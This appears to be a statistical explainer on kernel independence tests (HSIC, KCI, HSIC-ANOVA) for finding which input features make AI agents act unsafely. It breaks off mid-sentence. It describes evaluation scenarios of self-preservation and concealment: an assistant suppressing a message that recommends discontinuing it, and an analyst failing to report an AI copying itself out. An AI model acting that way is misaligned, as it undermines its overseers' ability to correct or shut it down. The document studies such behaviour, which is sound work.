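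Stratifying on many features quickly becomes impossible. Eleven other two-valued features define 2,048 groups, so most of the 400 runs would be alone in their group, with no other run to swap values with.

A numerical feature such as context length has to be divided into bins, and some confounding remains inside each bin. If lengths are evenly spread and both the tested feature and the unsafe rate change steadily with length, five equal bins remove 96% of the covariance that length creates. With enough runs, the remaining 4% can still produce a significant result.

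### A kernel test for conditional independence

The Kernel-based Conditional Independence test, or KCI, which Kun Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2011, avoids bins by using regression. Let X be the feature under test, Y the label, and Z the other features, which may include numbers or text. He and colleagues use this version:

1. Split the runs into a training set and a test set.
2. On the training set, learn to predict the kernel features of X from Z, and those of Y from Z. The method is kernel ridge regression, which predicts a weighted combination of the training runs' features, with the weights depending on how similar their Z is.
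3. On the test set, subtract the predictions from the actual features to get the *residuals*, the parts that Z didn't predict.
4. For each pair of test runs, multiply the inner product of their X residuals, the inner product of their Y residuals, and a kernel value for the similarity of their Z. KCI is the average over all pairs.
5. Give each run a random sign, +1 or −1, and multiply each pair's term by its two signs. Repeat this many times to approximate the distribution of KCI under conditional independence. The p-value is the share of these values above the original.

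Suppose X is the manager's message, Y is the label, Z is goal conflict, and both X and Y have linear kernels. In runs with a conflict, the correct predictions are 0.9 for the message and 0.12 for the label. The message residual is therefore 0.1 or −0.9, and the label residual is 0.88 or −0.12. Because the message has no effect on the label, the product of the two residuals averages zero.

The kernel on Z in step 4 matters when a feature has opposite effects in different conditions. If a manager's message made the agent safer in short threads and more dangerous in long ones, the products could average zero over all runs. Giving more weight to pairs of runs with similar thread lengths keeps the two effects from cancelling. In a simulation by He and colleagues, the covariance between X and Y changed sign as Z varied. The generalised covariance measure, a simpler test, could not detect the dependence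 because it averages the products over all values of Z.

### Why conditional tests raise false alarms

Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that no conditional independence test can work for all continuous data. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every continuous distribution with conditional independence, the test also detects conditional dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the continuous alternative. In an example from He and colleagues, two variables each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of Z plus separate noise. They look strongly dependent and Z looks irrelevant, even though Z explains all of their dependence.

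Confounders in real data are rarely this hard to detect, so the theorem doesn't explain why these tests fail so often in practice. He et al. attribute the failures to regression errors in step 2. They prove that if the correct predictions were known, a KCI test could have a valid level and power approaching 100% as the number of runs grows.

Regression errors can cause false alarms, as the example of the manager's message shows. If both regressions predict values only halfway between the overall average and the correct answer, then in runs with a conflict they predict 0.7 for the message instead of 0.9, and 0.10 for the label instead of 0.12. The residuals then average 0.2 and 0.02, and their product averages 0.004. In runs without a conflict, both residuals change sign, so the product again averages 0.004. This leaves a quarter of the original covariance of 0.016, even though the message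 has no effect. A simple 5% test of whether the average product is zero would raise a false alarm about 13% of the time with 400 test runs, and about 74% of the time with 4,000.

More test runs make the problem worse because KCI's threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the regression errors stay the same. Splitting the data doesn't help either, since regressions trained on separate runs can still make related errors.

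He et al. measured the effect in simulations with 200 training points, 200 test points and a 5% significance level. The false-alarm rate was 21% when X and Y depended on the same coordinate of Z, and 10% when they depended on different coordinates, which made the regression errors less related. In a simpler simulation with a single coordinate, 1,000 training points kept the rate under control at every bandwidth of the kernel on Z. With 200 points, some bandwidths gave many false alarms, and choosing the bandwidth to maximise power tended to favour those bandwidths.

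He and colleagues found the same problem with photographs of faces. The test asked whether one region of a face gives information about a person's age beyond what the rest of the face gives. In earlier work, a neural network already trained on other images predicted age, and the p-values stayed above 5%. When He and colleagues trained the same network from scratch, it predicted age less accurately, and the p-values dropped for every region. A tester who uses a worse regression could therefore wrongly conclude that a feature is influential.

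This is a serious limitation for logged prompts, where Z may be a whole text and there may be too few unsafe outputs to learn how the unsafe rate depends on Z. A significant KCI result is more convincing if it is still significant with a better regression and a larger training set.

### HSIC Lasso

A tester with hundreds of correlated features may want a short list without duplicates. Yamada, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2012), in *High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso*, introduced *HSIC Lasso* for this purpose. It approximates the label's centred Gram matrix L̄ by a weighted sum of the features' centred Gram matrices K̄ₖ. The weights αₖ can't be negative, and they minimise

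½ ‖L̄ − Σₖ αₖK̄ₖ‖² + λ Σₖ αₖ

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty λ sets many weights to exactly zero, and the method selects the features whose weights stay positive. Multiplying out the square gives, up to scaling,

constant − Σₖ αₖ HSIC(Xₖ, Y) + ½ Σₖ Σₗ αₖαₗ HSIC(Xₖ, Xₗ) + λ Σₖ αₖ

The sum with the minus sign rewards *relevance*, meaning a feature's dependence on the label. The double sum penalises *redundancy*, because it is large when two features that depend on each other both have large weights.

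*Ultra High-Dimensional Nonlinear Feature Selection for Big Biological Data* (2016) uses normalised HSIC and builds the list one feature at a time. Each feature's score is its normalised HSIC with the label, minus its normalised HSIC with each feature already selected times that feature's weight. In the email example, the normalised HSIC with the label is 0.0217 for goal conflict and 0.0139 for the manager's message, and it is 0.64 between the two features. Goal conflict enters first and gets a weight of 0.0217 − λ. The score of the message is then

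0.0139 − 0.64 × (0.0217 − λ) = 0.64λ

A feature needs a score above λ to enter, so the message stays out whatever the penalty.

That calculation uses expected counts, but counts in real samples vary. Which feature enters first depends on the 40 runs that have only one of the two. Among these, the tester would expect 2.4 unsafe runs with only the conflict and 0.8 with only the message. By chance, the message would have the stronger association in about one study in ten, and the two would tie in about one in six. HSIC Lasso could then select the message and drop the goal conflict. Yamada and colleagues mention running the method on many subsamples and counting how often it selects each feature, which could show when two features are this close.

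HSIC Lasso can also drop a feature that matters, because HSIC doesn't distinguish features that raise the unsafe rate from features that lower it. Suppose the agent is unsafe in 72% of runs with a goal conflict but no manager's message, 5.3% with both, 4.4% with neither, and 0% with only the message. The overall unsafe rate is still 12% with a goal conflict and 4% without one, but the rates for the message are reversed, at 4.8% with it and 11.2% without it. The HSIC values are the same as before, so the method again leaves out the message, even though the message now prevents most of the harm. Stratifying on goal conflict would reveal this.

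Da Veiga introduced HSIC Lasso to simulator studies, but noted that screening usually involves far fewer features than the method was designed for. HSIC Lasso suits logs with thousands of measured text features better than an experiment with 12 factors.

### Testing features after selecting them

In HSIC Lasso, λ controls how many features are selected, not the false-alarm rate, so selection is not a significance test. With 400 runs and λ = 0.001, the method would select a two-valued feature with no influence about half the time. De Lozzo and Marrel proposed a heuristic for calibrating the method, but getting p-values still requires a separate step.

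An ordinary HSIC test on the same runs doesn't solve this, because the method chose the features for their high HSIC in those runs. As with a learned kernel, the simplest solution is to select the features on one half of the runs and test them on the other.

Freidling, Poignard and colleagues (2020), in *Post-Selection Inference with HSIC-Lasso*, developed a method that tests features on the same data used to select them. The standard HSIC estimate isn't normally distributed under independence, so they use less precise estimates that are approximately normal, such as an average over blocks of runs. They show that a feature is selected exactly when these estimates satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Given the selection, the quantity under test therefore follows a normal distribution truncated at known limits, which they use to compute the p-value. They still set aside some runs to choose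 λ and, when there are very many features, to shorten the list beforehand.

The tester also has to decide whether to test the *HSIC target* or the *partial target*, both offered by Freidling and colleagues. The HSIC target is the feature's ordinary HSIC with the label, while the partial target adjusts for the other selected features. In the original email example, the manager's message has a positive HSIC target but a partial target of zero. But a zero partial target doesn't prove conditional independence, since it is also zero in the example where the message prevents most of the harm.

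### HSIC indices for correlated inputs

*A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* defines two indices that don't require independent inputs. For a set of features A, with all features together written as X and all features outside A as X₋A, they are

first-order index = HSIC(X_A, Y) / HSIC(X, Y)

total index = 1 − HSIC(X₋A, Y) / HSIC(X, Y)

For both indices to lie between 0 and 1, adding a feature to a set must never lower the set's HSIC with the output. Ordinary Gaussian kernels don't guarantee this, so the paper centres each feature's Gaussian kernel, adds 1, and multiplies the results to get the kernel for a set. Adding 1 adds a constant to each kernel's feature map, so the products in a set's feature map include all those for any subset. The subset's cross-covariance operator is then part of the full set's operator, so its HSIC, which is the operator's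 sum of squares, can't be greater.

The indices don't distinguish a proxy from a cause. In the email example, with the same bandwidth for both features, goal conflict has first-order and total indices of 0.61, and the manager's message has 0.39 for both. Yet the message has no causal effect, and it adds no information about the label once goal conflict is known.

The paper's own test on a simple financial model gives a similar result. The output is 20X₁ + 16X₂ + 12X₃ + 10X₄ + 4X₅, and a parameter ρ controls the correlations, which reach 0.8 between X₁ and X₅. With 2,000 samples for each value of ρ, the total HSIC index of X₅ rises with ρ until it overtakes those of X₃ and X₄, although X₅ has the smallest coefficient. By its total Sobol' index, X₅ instead appears nearly irrelevant at ρ = 1, because the other inputs can largely substitute for it.

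The paper treats the high rank of X₅ as correct because the output distribution changes noticeably when X₅ is at its mean. But this comparison conditions on X₅, and samples with X₅ near its mean also tend to have X₁ near its mean. At ρ = 1, conditioning on X₅ removes 34% of the output's variance, whereas setting X₅ to its mean while the other inputs vary as before would remove only 11%. The index is therefore useful for predicting the output from X₅, but it exaggerates the effect of changing X₅.

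A second experiment used a model of a cholera epidemic. With 1,500 samples, the indices of most parameters changed considerably between independent and correlated inputs, though one parameter had little influence in both cases. The paper gives no significance test for the indices, and it reports that the median bandwidth works poorly with many inputs.

### What it means for a feature to matter

These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because "this feature matters" has several meanings. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish five senses of relevance by what it takes for a feature to be irrelevant:

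| Sense | The feature is irrelevant if | Manager's message in the original example |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | it is independent of the output | Relevant |
| Conditional | it is independent of the output given all other features | Irrelevant |
| Risk-based | leaving it out doesn't worsen the best prediction a class of models can make | Irrelevant, if the models can use goal conflict |
| Functional | changing it never changes the output of a given prediction function | Irrelevant, if the function gives the true unsafe rates |
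| Causal | setting it to a different value doesn't change the distribution of the output | Irrelevant |

An ordinary HSIC test checks for marginal relevance, but most testers want to know about causal relevance. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if the tester assigns a feature's values at random, the feature is marginally irrelevant exactly when it is causally irrelevant. HSIC screening therefore supports causal conclusions when the data come from a randomised experiment, but not when they come from logs.

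Conditional relevance isn't a reliable substitute. Suppose urgency causes leaks only by making the agent skip its confirmation step. Among runs with the same confirmation behaviour, urgency is then independent of leaks, so a conditional test would find it irrelevant even though it causes them. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) explains that the same pattern of dependence arises when the middle variable causes the other two. No independence test on these three variables can distinguish the two cases.

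Conditioning on a common effect of two variables can also create a dependence between them, as it did earlier with goal conflict and forged emails among the unsafe runs. Suppose transcripts are long whenever the user asks for detailed explanations or the agent does something unsafe, and short otherwise. Half of 400 runs include the request, which doesn't affect safety, and 16 runs in each half are unsafe. Among the long transcripts, 16 of the 200 with the request are unsafe (8%), compared with all 16 without it, so the request seems to make the agent much safer. Testers should therefore avoid conditioning on anything that happens after the agent starts work.

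Raskutti and colleagues compared common feature-importance methods in simulations with 18 features and 50 to 5,000 samples. When each influential feature had a closely correlated proxy, ordinary correlation gave the proxies high importance, while *knockoffs* gave them almost none. Knockoffs compare each feature with a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no further link to the output. They separated the proxies from the influential features better as the sample grew. When two near-identical features both affected the output, measuring the loss from dropping one feature at a time gave little importance to either, because the other supplied the same information.

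These adjustments cannot correct for an unrecorded confounder. For example, users who intend to misuse the agent may write in a particular style, and the logs contain the style but not the intention. In Raskutti and colleagues' framework, such a style is relevant in every sense except the causal one. A tester who still has access to the agent can take a random sample of logged prompts, change the style of a randomly chosen half, reword the other half in its original style, and run them all. The style is then independent of the user's intention, even if the intention was never recorded.

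## Features that matter only in combination

Random draws remove confounding, but testing factors one at a time can still miss some that matter. Suppose the email agent works for either the sales team or the legal team, and each request comes from one of these two teams. The tester tosses a fair coin for each. The agent is more likely to do something unsafe when its own team asks:

| | Request from sales | Request from legal | Average |
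|---|---|---|---|
| Agent works for sales | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| Agent works for legal | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| Average | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The unsafe rate is 8% for both values of each factor, so each factor has an HSIC of zero with the label, and more runs won't change that. This is a *pure interaction*, an effect that exists only in the combination of factors.

The pair does depend on the label. If the pair is treated as one factor with four equally likely values and given an equality kernel, each joint probability for unsafe runs differs from the product of its marginals by 0.25 × (0.12 − 0.08) = 0.01 or 0.25 × (0.04 − 0.08) = −0.01. The differences for safe runs have the opposite signs. The squares of all eight differences add up to an HSIC of 0.0008.

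### When the effects cancel exactly

Let q be the share of requests that come from legal. Moving the agent from sales to legal changes its average unsafe rate by

(1 − q) × (4% − 12%) + q × (12% − 4%)

This is zero only if q is exactly one half. In general, a factor has zero HSIC with a 0/1 label if its effects in different conditions, weighted by how often each condition occurs, add up to zero.

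If only 30% of requests come from legal, the unsafe rate is 9.6% when the agent works for sales and 6.4% when it works for legal. With 400 runs, an ordinary test would detect this weak effect about 22% of the time; it would need about 2,300 runs to reach 80% power. The unsafe rate would still be 8% for requests from either team, because the agent works for each team equally often.

Most interactions are easier to detect by testing one feature at a time. In the earlier example, a goal conflict was dangerous only if the agent could delete messages, but it still raised the average unsafe rate from 4% to 12%. *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions* (Sejdinovic, Gretton and Bergsma, 2013) uses coffee as an example of a pure interaction, since neither sugar nor stirring sweetens it alone. But if an experimenter tossed one coin to decide whether to add sugar and another to decide whether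 to stir, half of the sugared cups would be sweet and none of the unsugared cups would be, so an ordinary test of sugar alone would detect its effect.

Exact cancellation is more plausible when the danger depends on whether two features match, such as the agent's team and the requester's, or the language of a prompt and that of an attached document. A tester who anticipates this can add "request from the agent's own team" as a factor without any extra runs. Its HSIC is 0.0016, the same as for goal conflict.

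### Testing every pair and triple

The direct remedy is to test combinations. Twelve factors form 66 pairs and 220 triples.

A pair of factors can have a large HSIC without interacting. Goal conflict paired with a coin toss that has no effect also has an HSIC of 0.0008, and all 11 pairs that include goal conflict would show some dependence. For two-valued factors set by fair coins, the tester can avoid this by testing whether the unsafe rate depends on whether the two values match. Only an interaction can make the rate differ between matching runs and the others, because the factors' separate effects change both rates equally.

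For other kinds of factors, Sejdinovic and colleagues use a kernel version of the *Lancaster interaction*. With factors A and B and label Y, it is

P(A,B,Y) − P(A,B)P(Y) − P(A,Y)P(B) − P(B,Y)P(A) + 2P(A)P(B)P(Y)

For unsafe runs in which both teams are sales, this is 0.03 − 0.02 − 0.02 − 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.01. For goal conflict and the irrelevant coin, it is zero in every cell. A nonzero value means that none of the three variables is independent of the other two together, but a zero value doesn't prove that one of them is.

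Testing many combinations calls for a stricter threshold. The table shows the effect of the Bonferroni correction on the chance of detecting the two teams, using the matching test:

| Tests | Level for each | Fewest shuffles | Power with 400 runs | Runs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair chosen in advance | 5% | 19 | 84% | 360 |
| All 66 pairs | 0.076% | 1,319 | 34% | 820 |
| All single factors, pairs and triples (298) | 0.017% | 5,959 | 21% | 980 |

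The number of runs needed grows slowly, so testing all pairs is practical for two-valued factors, but it is much harder for factors with many values. Two ten-valued factors have 100 combinations, so 400 runs would give each combination about four runs, and most combinations would have no unsafe runs.

### Testing groups of factors

A tester can try to run fewer tests by dividing the inputs into groups, testing each group, and splitting only the groups that change the output. Sequential bifurcation, an engineering version of this method, switches all the inputs in a group together. It works well if only a few inputs matter and they all push the output in the same direction. It would miss the effect of the two teams, because switching both from sales to legal leaves the unsafe rate at 12%.

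With randomly drawn factors, the tester can instead compute HSIC between the label and the group's whole combination of values, which can detect the two teams if they are in the same group. But if the tester randomly divides the 12 factors into two groups of six, the teams have a 55% chance of being in different groups. Neither group then depends on the label, although the full set does. With five separate random divisions, the chance that the teams are apart every time falls to about 5%. The tester can also form four groups of three and test all six ways of joining two groups, which puts every pair of factors together at least once.

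But larger groups need more runs. Six two-valued factors have 64 combinations, and an equality kernel on the whole group would need about 1,500 runs to detect the two teams with 80% power, even for a single test at the 5% level. Testing all 66 pairs takes only 820 runs. With all 12 factors in one group, there are 4,096 combinations, so only about 20 of the 79,800 pairs of runs in the study would match. The Gram matrix would be close to the identity, and the test would have almost no power. Grouping reduces the computation needed for testing, which is already small here, but requires more of the expensive agent runs.

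### Splitting HSIC into main effects and interactions

Sobol' indices measure the interaction of two inputs as the variance they explain together minus the variance that each explains alone. The same subtraction fails for ordinary HSIC. With equality kernels, goal conflict has an HSIC of 0.0016, the irrelevant coin has 0, and the two together have 0.0008. Subtracting gives an interaction of −0.0008, although the two inputs don't interact. The equality kernel for the pair treats two runs with a goal conflict as completely different if their coins differ, so adding the coin lowers the HSIC.

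Da Veiga (2021), in *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects*, proved that HSIC does have a clean split, now called *HSIC-ANOVA* (after analysis of variance), if the input kernels meet two requirements:

- Each factor's kernel has the form 1 + k, where k averages to zero. For any value x, the mean of k(x, X′) over random draws X′ of the factor must be 0.
- The kernel for a group of factors is the product of their individual kernels.

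For two factors, the product is

(1 + k₁)(1 + k₂) = 1 + k₁ + k₂ + k₁k₂

The HSIC of a sum of kernels is the sum of their HSIC values, and the constant 1 contributes nothing. The pair's HSIC is therefore the sum of a part from k₁, a part from k₂ and an interaction part from k₁k₂.

The zero average keeps main effects out of the k₁k₂ part. If the label depends only on the first factor, each covariance in this part is the covariance between the label's feature and a feature of the first factor, multiplied by the average of a feature of the second. That average is zero, so the interaction is zero.

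A two-valued factor set by a fair coin can use k = ½ for equal values and −½ for different ones. The table compares this choice with the ordinary equality kernel:

| Pair | Kernel | First factor | Second factor | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict, irrelevant coin | Equality | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.0008 | −0.0008 |
| Goal conflict, irrelevant coin | 1 + k | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0 |
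| Agent's team, requester's team | Equality | 0 | 0 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Agent's team, requester's team | 1 + k | 0 | 0 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |

The argument also requires the factors to be independent of each other, because otherwise the covariance doesn't break up into that product. The HSIC indices for correlated inputs described earlier don't require independence, but they also don't separate main effects from interactions.

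### Sobolev kernels

For a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, Da Veiga suggests *Sobolev kernels*. The simplest has

k(x, x′) = (x − ½)(x′ − ½) + ½[(x − x′)² − |x − x′| + 1/6]

Both terms average to zero over x′. To use this kernel for context length, the tester replaces each length with the probability of drawing a shorter one. If lengths are spread evenly up to 100,000 tokens, a length of 25,000 tokens becomes 0.25.

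Sarazin, Marrel and colleagues (2022), in *More about HSIC-ANOVA indices*, derived this kernel's features, which are the waves √2 cos(πjx) with weights 1/(πj)² for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. They also showed that Sobolev kernels are characteristic, but warned against the next smoother kernel in the family because it behaves almost like a linear kernel and so detects nonlinear patterns poorly.

A tester can also correct an existing kernel, using a formula that Da Veiga takes from work by Durrande and colleagues. The corrected kernel is k(x, x′) − a(x)a(x′)/ā, where a(x) is the average similarity of x to a random draw and ā is the average of a(x). Computing these averages takes only a short sum for a factor with a few values, but usually requires numerical integration for a Gaussian kernel.

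The kernel also determines how much interactions count. The strongest wave of one input has a weight of 1/π², or about 0.1, while the strongest product of waves from two inputs has a weight of only about 0.01. This helps explain why Sarazin found almost no interaction between X₁ and X₃ in the Ishigami function with HSIC-ANOVA, even though X₃ affects the output only by multiplying sin(X₁) and Sobol' indices show a strong interaction. *Kernel-based measures of association between inputs and outputs using ANOVA* (2023) objects to HSIC indices in general because they measure transformed inputs and outputs instead of the originals. The Ishigami result supports that objection, at least for anyone who reads the indices as a description of the system.

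### First-order and total-order indices

The first-order and total-order indices have the same formulas as the indices for correlated inputs. If X is all the factors together and X₋ᵢ is all of them except factor i, the first-order index is HSIC(Xᵢ, Y) / HSIC(X, Y), which is the factor's main effect as a share of the total dependence between the factors and Y. The total-order index, 1 − HSIC(X₋ᵢ, Y) / HSIC(X, Y), also includes every interaction that involves the factor.

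Suppose an unsafe rate of 8% rises by 4 percentage points when there is a goal conflict and falls by 4 when there isn't. It also rises by 4 points when the teams match and falls by 4 when they differ. The main effect of goal conflict is 0.0016 and the interaction of the teams is 0.0008, so the total is 0.0024.

| Factor | First-order | Total-order |
|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Agent's team | 0 | 0.33 |
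| Requester's team | 0 | 0.33 |

The total-order indices add up to 1.33 because the interaction is counted once for each team. Matching teams change the unsafe rate as much as a goal conflict does, but with these kernels the index for their interaction is only half as large. Da Veiga also defines *HSIC-Shapley effects*, which divide each interaction equally among the factors involved when the factors are independent. Here they would be 0.67 for goal conflict and 0.17 for each team. These effects add up to 1 even when factors are correlated, but they then mix correlations with interactions.

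A tester can estimate all the indices from one set of runs by multiplying the factors' Gram matrices entry by entry and using the usual HSIC estimators. Twelve factors require 25 HSIC values: one for each factor, one for each set that leaves a factor out, and one for the full set. Whatever the number of factors, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs.

Despite that rate, the estimates can be poor when a 0/1 label is rare. If the email agent's other nine factors have no effect, the true HSIC of the full set is still 0.0024. With 400 runs and the two-valued kernel above, the V-statistic would be too high by about 0.047, roughly 20 times the true value. The unbiased estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.0019, nearly as large as the true value, so the denominator of every index would be very noisy. Multiplying each k by a constant below 1 reduces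 the noise, but it shrinks the interactions more than the main effects.

### Testing whether a total-order index is zero

To test the total-order index, the tester must know how its estimate varies when one factor has no effect but the others may. The tester therefore has to shuffle that factor's values instead of the labels. After each shuffle, Sarazin recomputes the index's numerator, HSIC(X, Y) − HSIC(X₋ᵢ, Y). If the tester drew the factor's values at random, independently of the other factors, and the factor has no effect in any combination, every order of its values is equally likely, so the test keeps its level exactly.

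The shuffle tests whether the factor is independent of the label and the other factors taken together. Sarazin describes it as a test of whether the factor and the output are independent, which is a weaker hypothesis. A tester looking for pure interactions needs the stronger one. The agent's team, for example, is independent of the label, yet its total-order index is 0.33.

To compare this test with an ordinary HSIC test, Sarazin added γ cos(πU₁) cos(πU₂) to the Ishigami function, where U₁ and U₂ are the first two inputs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The table shows how often each test detected each input in 200 repeats with 50 runs:

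| γ | Test | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary | 88% | 7% | 22% |
| 0 | Total-order | 87% | 19% | 19% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 59% | 63% | 5% |
| 10 | Total-order | 92% | 94% | 7% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 65% | 70% | 7% |
| 100 | Total-order | 100% | 100% | 6% |

The total-order test is clearly better when the interaction is strong, but the comparison favours it because Sarazin chose the added term to boost HSIC-ANOVA interactions. The term multiplies the Sobolev kernel's strongest wave for the first input by the same wave for the second. The ordinary test still detected the first two inputs most of the time because each also changes the spread of the output. If the output were a 0/1 label and the effects cancelled exactly, the ordinary test would have no dependence to detect.

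*Recent advances in the understanding and implementation of the HSIC-ANOVA decomposition* (Sarazin, Marrel and colleagues, 2025) describes three total-order tests for different ranges of sample size. It also reports a larger simulation study in which these tests can be more powerful, especially when inputs interact. The analysis covers only independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Software for these tests is still limited. *testHSIC* (Da Veiga, Marrel and colleagues, 2024), the manual page for an R routine, describes only tests of one input at a time. Moldovan, in *HSIC-Based Distributional Sensitivity*, documents another R package that briefly offered a total-order p-value. This p-value came from a bootstrap that resampled whole runs, so each output stayed with its own inputs. A review in May 2026 found that every input got the lowest possible p-value even when the output was pure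 noise, and Moldovan removed the feature. The package's index has a related flaw. Because it is 1 minus the normalised HSIC of all the other inputs, it is close to 1 for every input when none of them matters.

For the email agent, even a correct total-order test would have little power. Each factor belongs to 2,048 combinations, and all of them add noise to its index. With 400 runs and the two-valued kernel, the test would detect the agent's team about 24% of the time at the 5% level, and about 5% of the time after a Bonferroni correction for 12 factors. Testing all 66 pairs for a match has a 34% chance of finding the two teams, even after the stricter correction for 66 tests. The total-order test makes more sense when there are few factors or when the tester suspects interactions among three or more.

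Engineers still usually begin with single-factor tests. The workflow that Marrel and Iooss presented in 2026 starts by screening each input separately with HSIC, then fits its first approximation of the simulator only to the inputs that pass. This screening would usually exclude an input that acts only through a pure interaction, before the approximation could reveal its effect.

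## Evidence from AI systems and the comparison with regression

Almost all the evidence for HSIC screening comes from simulators. Researchers have also used HSIC on AI systems, but mostly as a score, without testing whether the value could be due to chance. No published study appears to use an HSIC test to find which input features lead a language model to unsafe outputs. The closest experiments vary suitable features and analyse the results with regression or by comparing rates of unsafe outputs, so we can work out what HSIC would have added.

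### Which parts of an image matter

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, used HSIC to explain the outputs of image classifiers that they treated as black boxes. They divided a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and made 764 or 1,536 masked copies, blacking out each patch at random with probability one half. They then ran the classifier on every copy and computed HSIC between each patch's mask value and the classifier's output. This is screening with 49 two-valued factors, except that the results apply only to that photograph.

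The evaluation used 1,000 photographs and three measures. Deletion removes the most important patches first and measures how quickly the classifier's score falls. Insertion adds them to a blank image and measures how quickly the score rises. μFidelity hides random sets of pixels and measures how closely the fall in the score matches the importance given to those pixels. Its estimates were noisy. The table shows deletion and insertion for one of the four classifiers. RISE is an earlier black-box method that also uses random masks.

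| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, 764 runs | 0.106 | 0.470 | 1.0 |
| HSIC, 1,536 runs | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.7 |
| Sobol' indices | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.3 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.4 |

HSIC had the best deletion score of the black-box methods on all four classifiers, and RISE had the best insertion score. With an object detector, HSIC came first of three methods on insertion and μFidelity but last on deletion. The gain in accuracy therefore depends on the measure, but HSIC was clearly faster, taking 34 seconds per image with the detector compared with 155 and 192 for the other two methods.

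Novello and colleagues ranked the patches without running an independence test. Their biased estimator tends to give even irrelevant patches a positive score, and the heat map has no cut-off. A permutation test would have supplied a cut-off without running the classifier again.

The HSIC-ANOVA kernel for two-valued factors can also score pairs of patches. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single patch scored 8.2. But the photographs were chosen to illustrate such interactions, and the highest score among 1,176 pairs will be large partly by chance.

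### Scores computed inside language models

Later work applied HSIC to the *hidden states* of language models, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. Computing HSIC on them requires access to the model's internals.

*HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) uses HSIC to detect hallucinations, meaning fluent answers that are false or that the source text doesn't support. It assumes that such answers depend less on the prompt. The method picks up to 20 key tokens from the prompt and the same number from the answer, computes a modified HSIC between the two sets of hidden states, and flags the answer if the score is below a threshold.

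The tests covered six open models and four question-answering datasets. They measured AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random hallucinated one. On average, the method's AUC was about 29% higher in relative terms than that of the best rival using only one answer per question. It was about 3% higher than that of the best method that compares several answers, and took half the computing time. The results varied a lot between datasets. With Llama-3-8B, the method's AUC was 77% on questions about a given passage, compared with 67% for the best rival. On trivia questions without a passage, it was 66%, compared with 81% for the best rival.

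The method doesn't run an independence test, and its data don't suit one. HSIC needs paired observations, but the method chooses the prompt tokens and answer tokens separately, so nothing links the first prompt token to the first answer token. With two tokens on each side, the score is the similarity between the prompt tokens multiplied by the similarity between the answer tokens, divided by four. Swapping the answer tokens doesn't change the score, so it can't measure dependence. With 20 tokens, the pairing does affect the score, but similarity within each set still raises it. The score may be a useful detector, but a low value doesn't show that an answer is statistically independent of its prompt.

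Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, computed HSIC between a reasoning model's hidden state at each step of a maths problem and its hidden state for the correct answer. They called a step a peak if its HSIC value was more than 1.5 interquartile ranges (the width of the middle half of the values) above the upper quartile. Between 0.5% and 4.8% of steps were peaks, depending on the model, and many corresponded to words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "So".

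This rule isn't an independence test either. It would flag about 0.35% of values drawn from a normal distribution, close to the lowest of those figures. The stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which Qian and colleagues stopped the models from producing these words. Reasoning accuracy fell sharply, while suppressing the same number of random tokens made little difference.

Researchers also use HSIC in *unlearning*, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) uses it for unlearning in language models. In *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues used it to check whether unlearning had worked, mainly in image classifiers. They split a set of images into two halves, computed HSIC between the classifier's activations for the two halves, and repeated this for 200 random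 pairings. They then compared the 200 values with those for images known to be inside or outside the training data.

A significance test of the difference in HSIC values between training images and new images gave a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for a trained classifier and 0.08 for an untrained one. This test compares two sets of HSIC values with each other, not one HSIC value with what independence predicts. The 200 pairings also reuse the same images, so they aren't independent observations, and the tiny p-value exaggerates the evidence. The method's performance in classifying whole sets of images is a better guide. Its F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 and was generally higher for larger sets.

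### Tests on generated text

*Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text* (2026) is closer to screening, because it tests text that a language model wrote and controls the false-alarm rate. The null hypothesis is that the generated text contains no information about some variable beyond what the source text contains. For example, a summary of a speech should reveal nothing about the speaker's party that the speech doesn't. The paper applies the tests to German parliamentary speeches to check for bias. Some tests rejected independence, but the paper lists four alternative explanations that it can't rule out.

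*Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* (2026) also uses statistical tests to evaluate language models. Its null hypothesis concerns only the average output, whereas HSIC tests for full independence.

### The UK AI Security Institute's experiment

The study with the most suitable data is *Propensity Inference*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 23 language models in 11 environments and set 12 factors independently at random for each run. Each environment gave the model an opportunity for *unsanctioned behaviour*, meaning actions that humans would disapprove of. In one, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive sees and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a model acting as a security analyst can fail to report that an AI may have copied itself out of the company's systems.

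Another language model judged each run against a description written for that environment and labelled 132,669 of the 628,653 runs (21%) as unsanctioned. About 6% of attempted runs failed. According to the error messages, outside infrastructure caused over 95% of these failures, so they are unlikely to have depended on what the models did.

The analysis used logistic regression:

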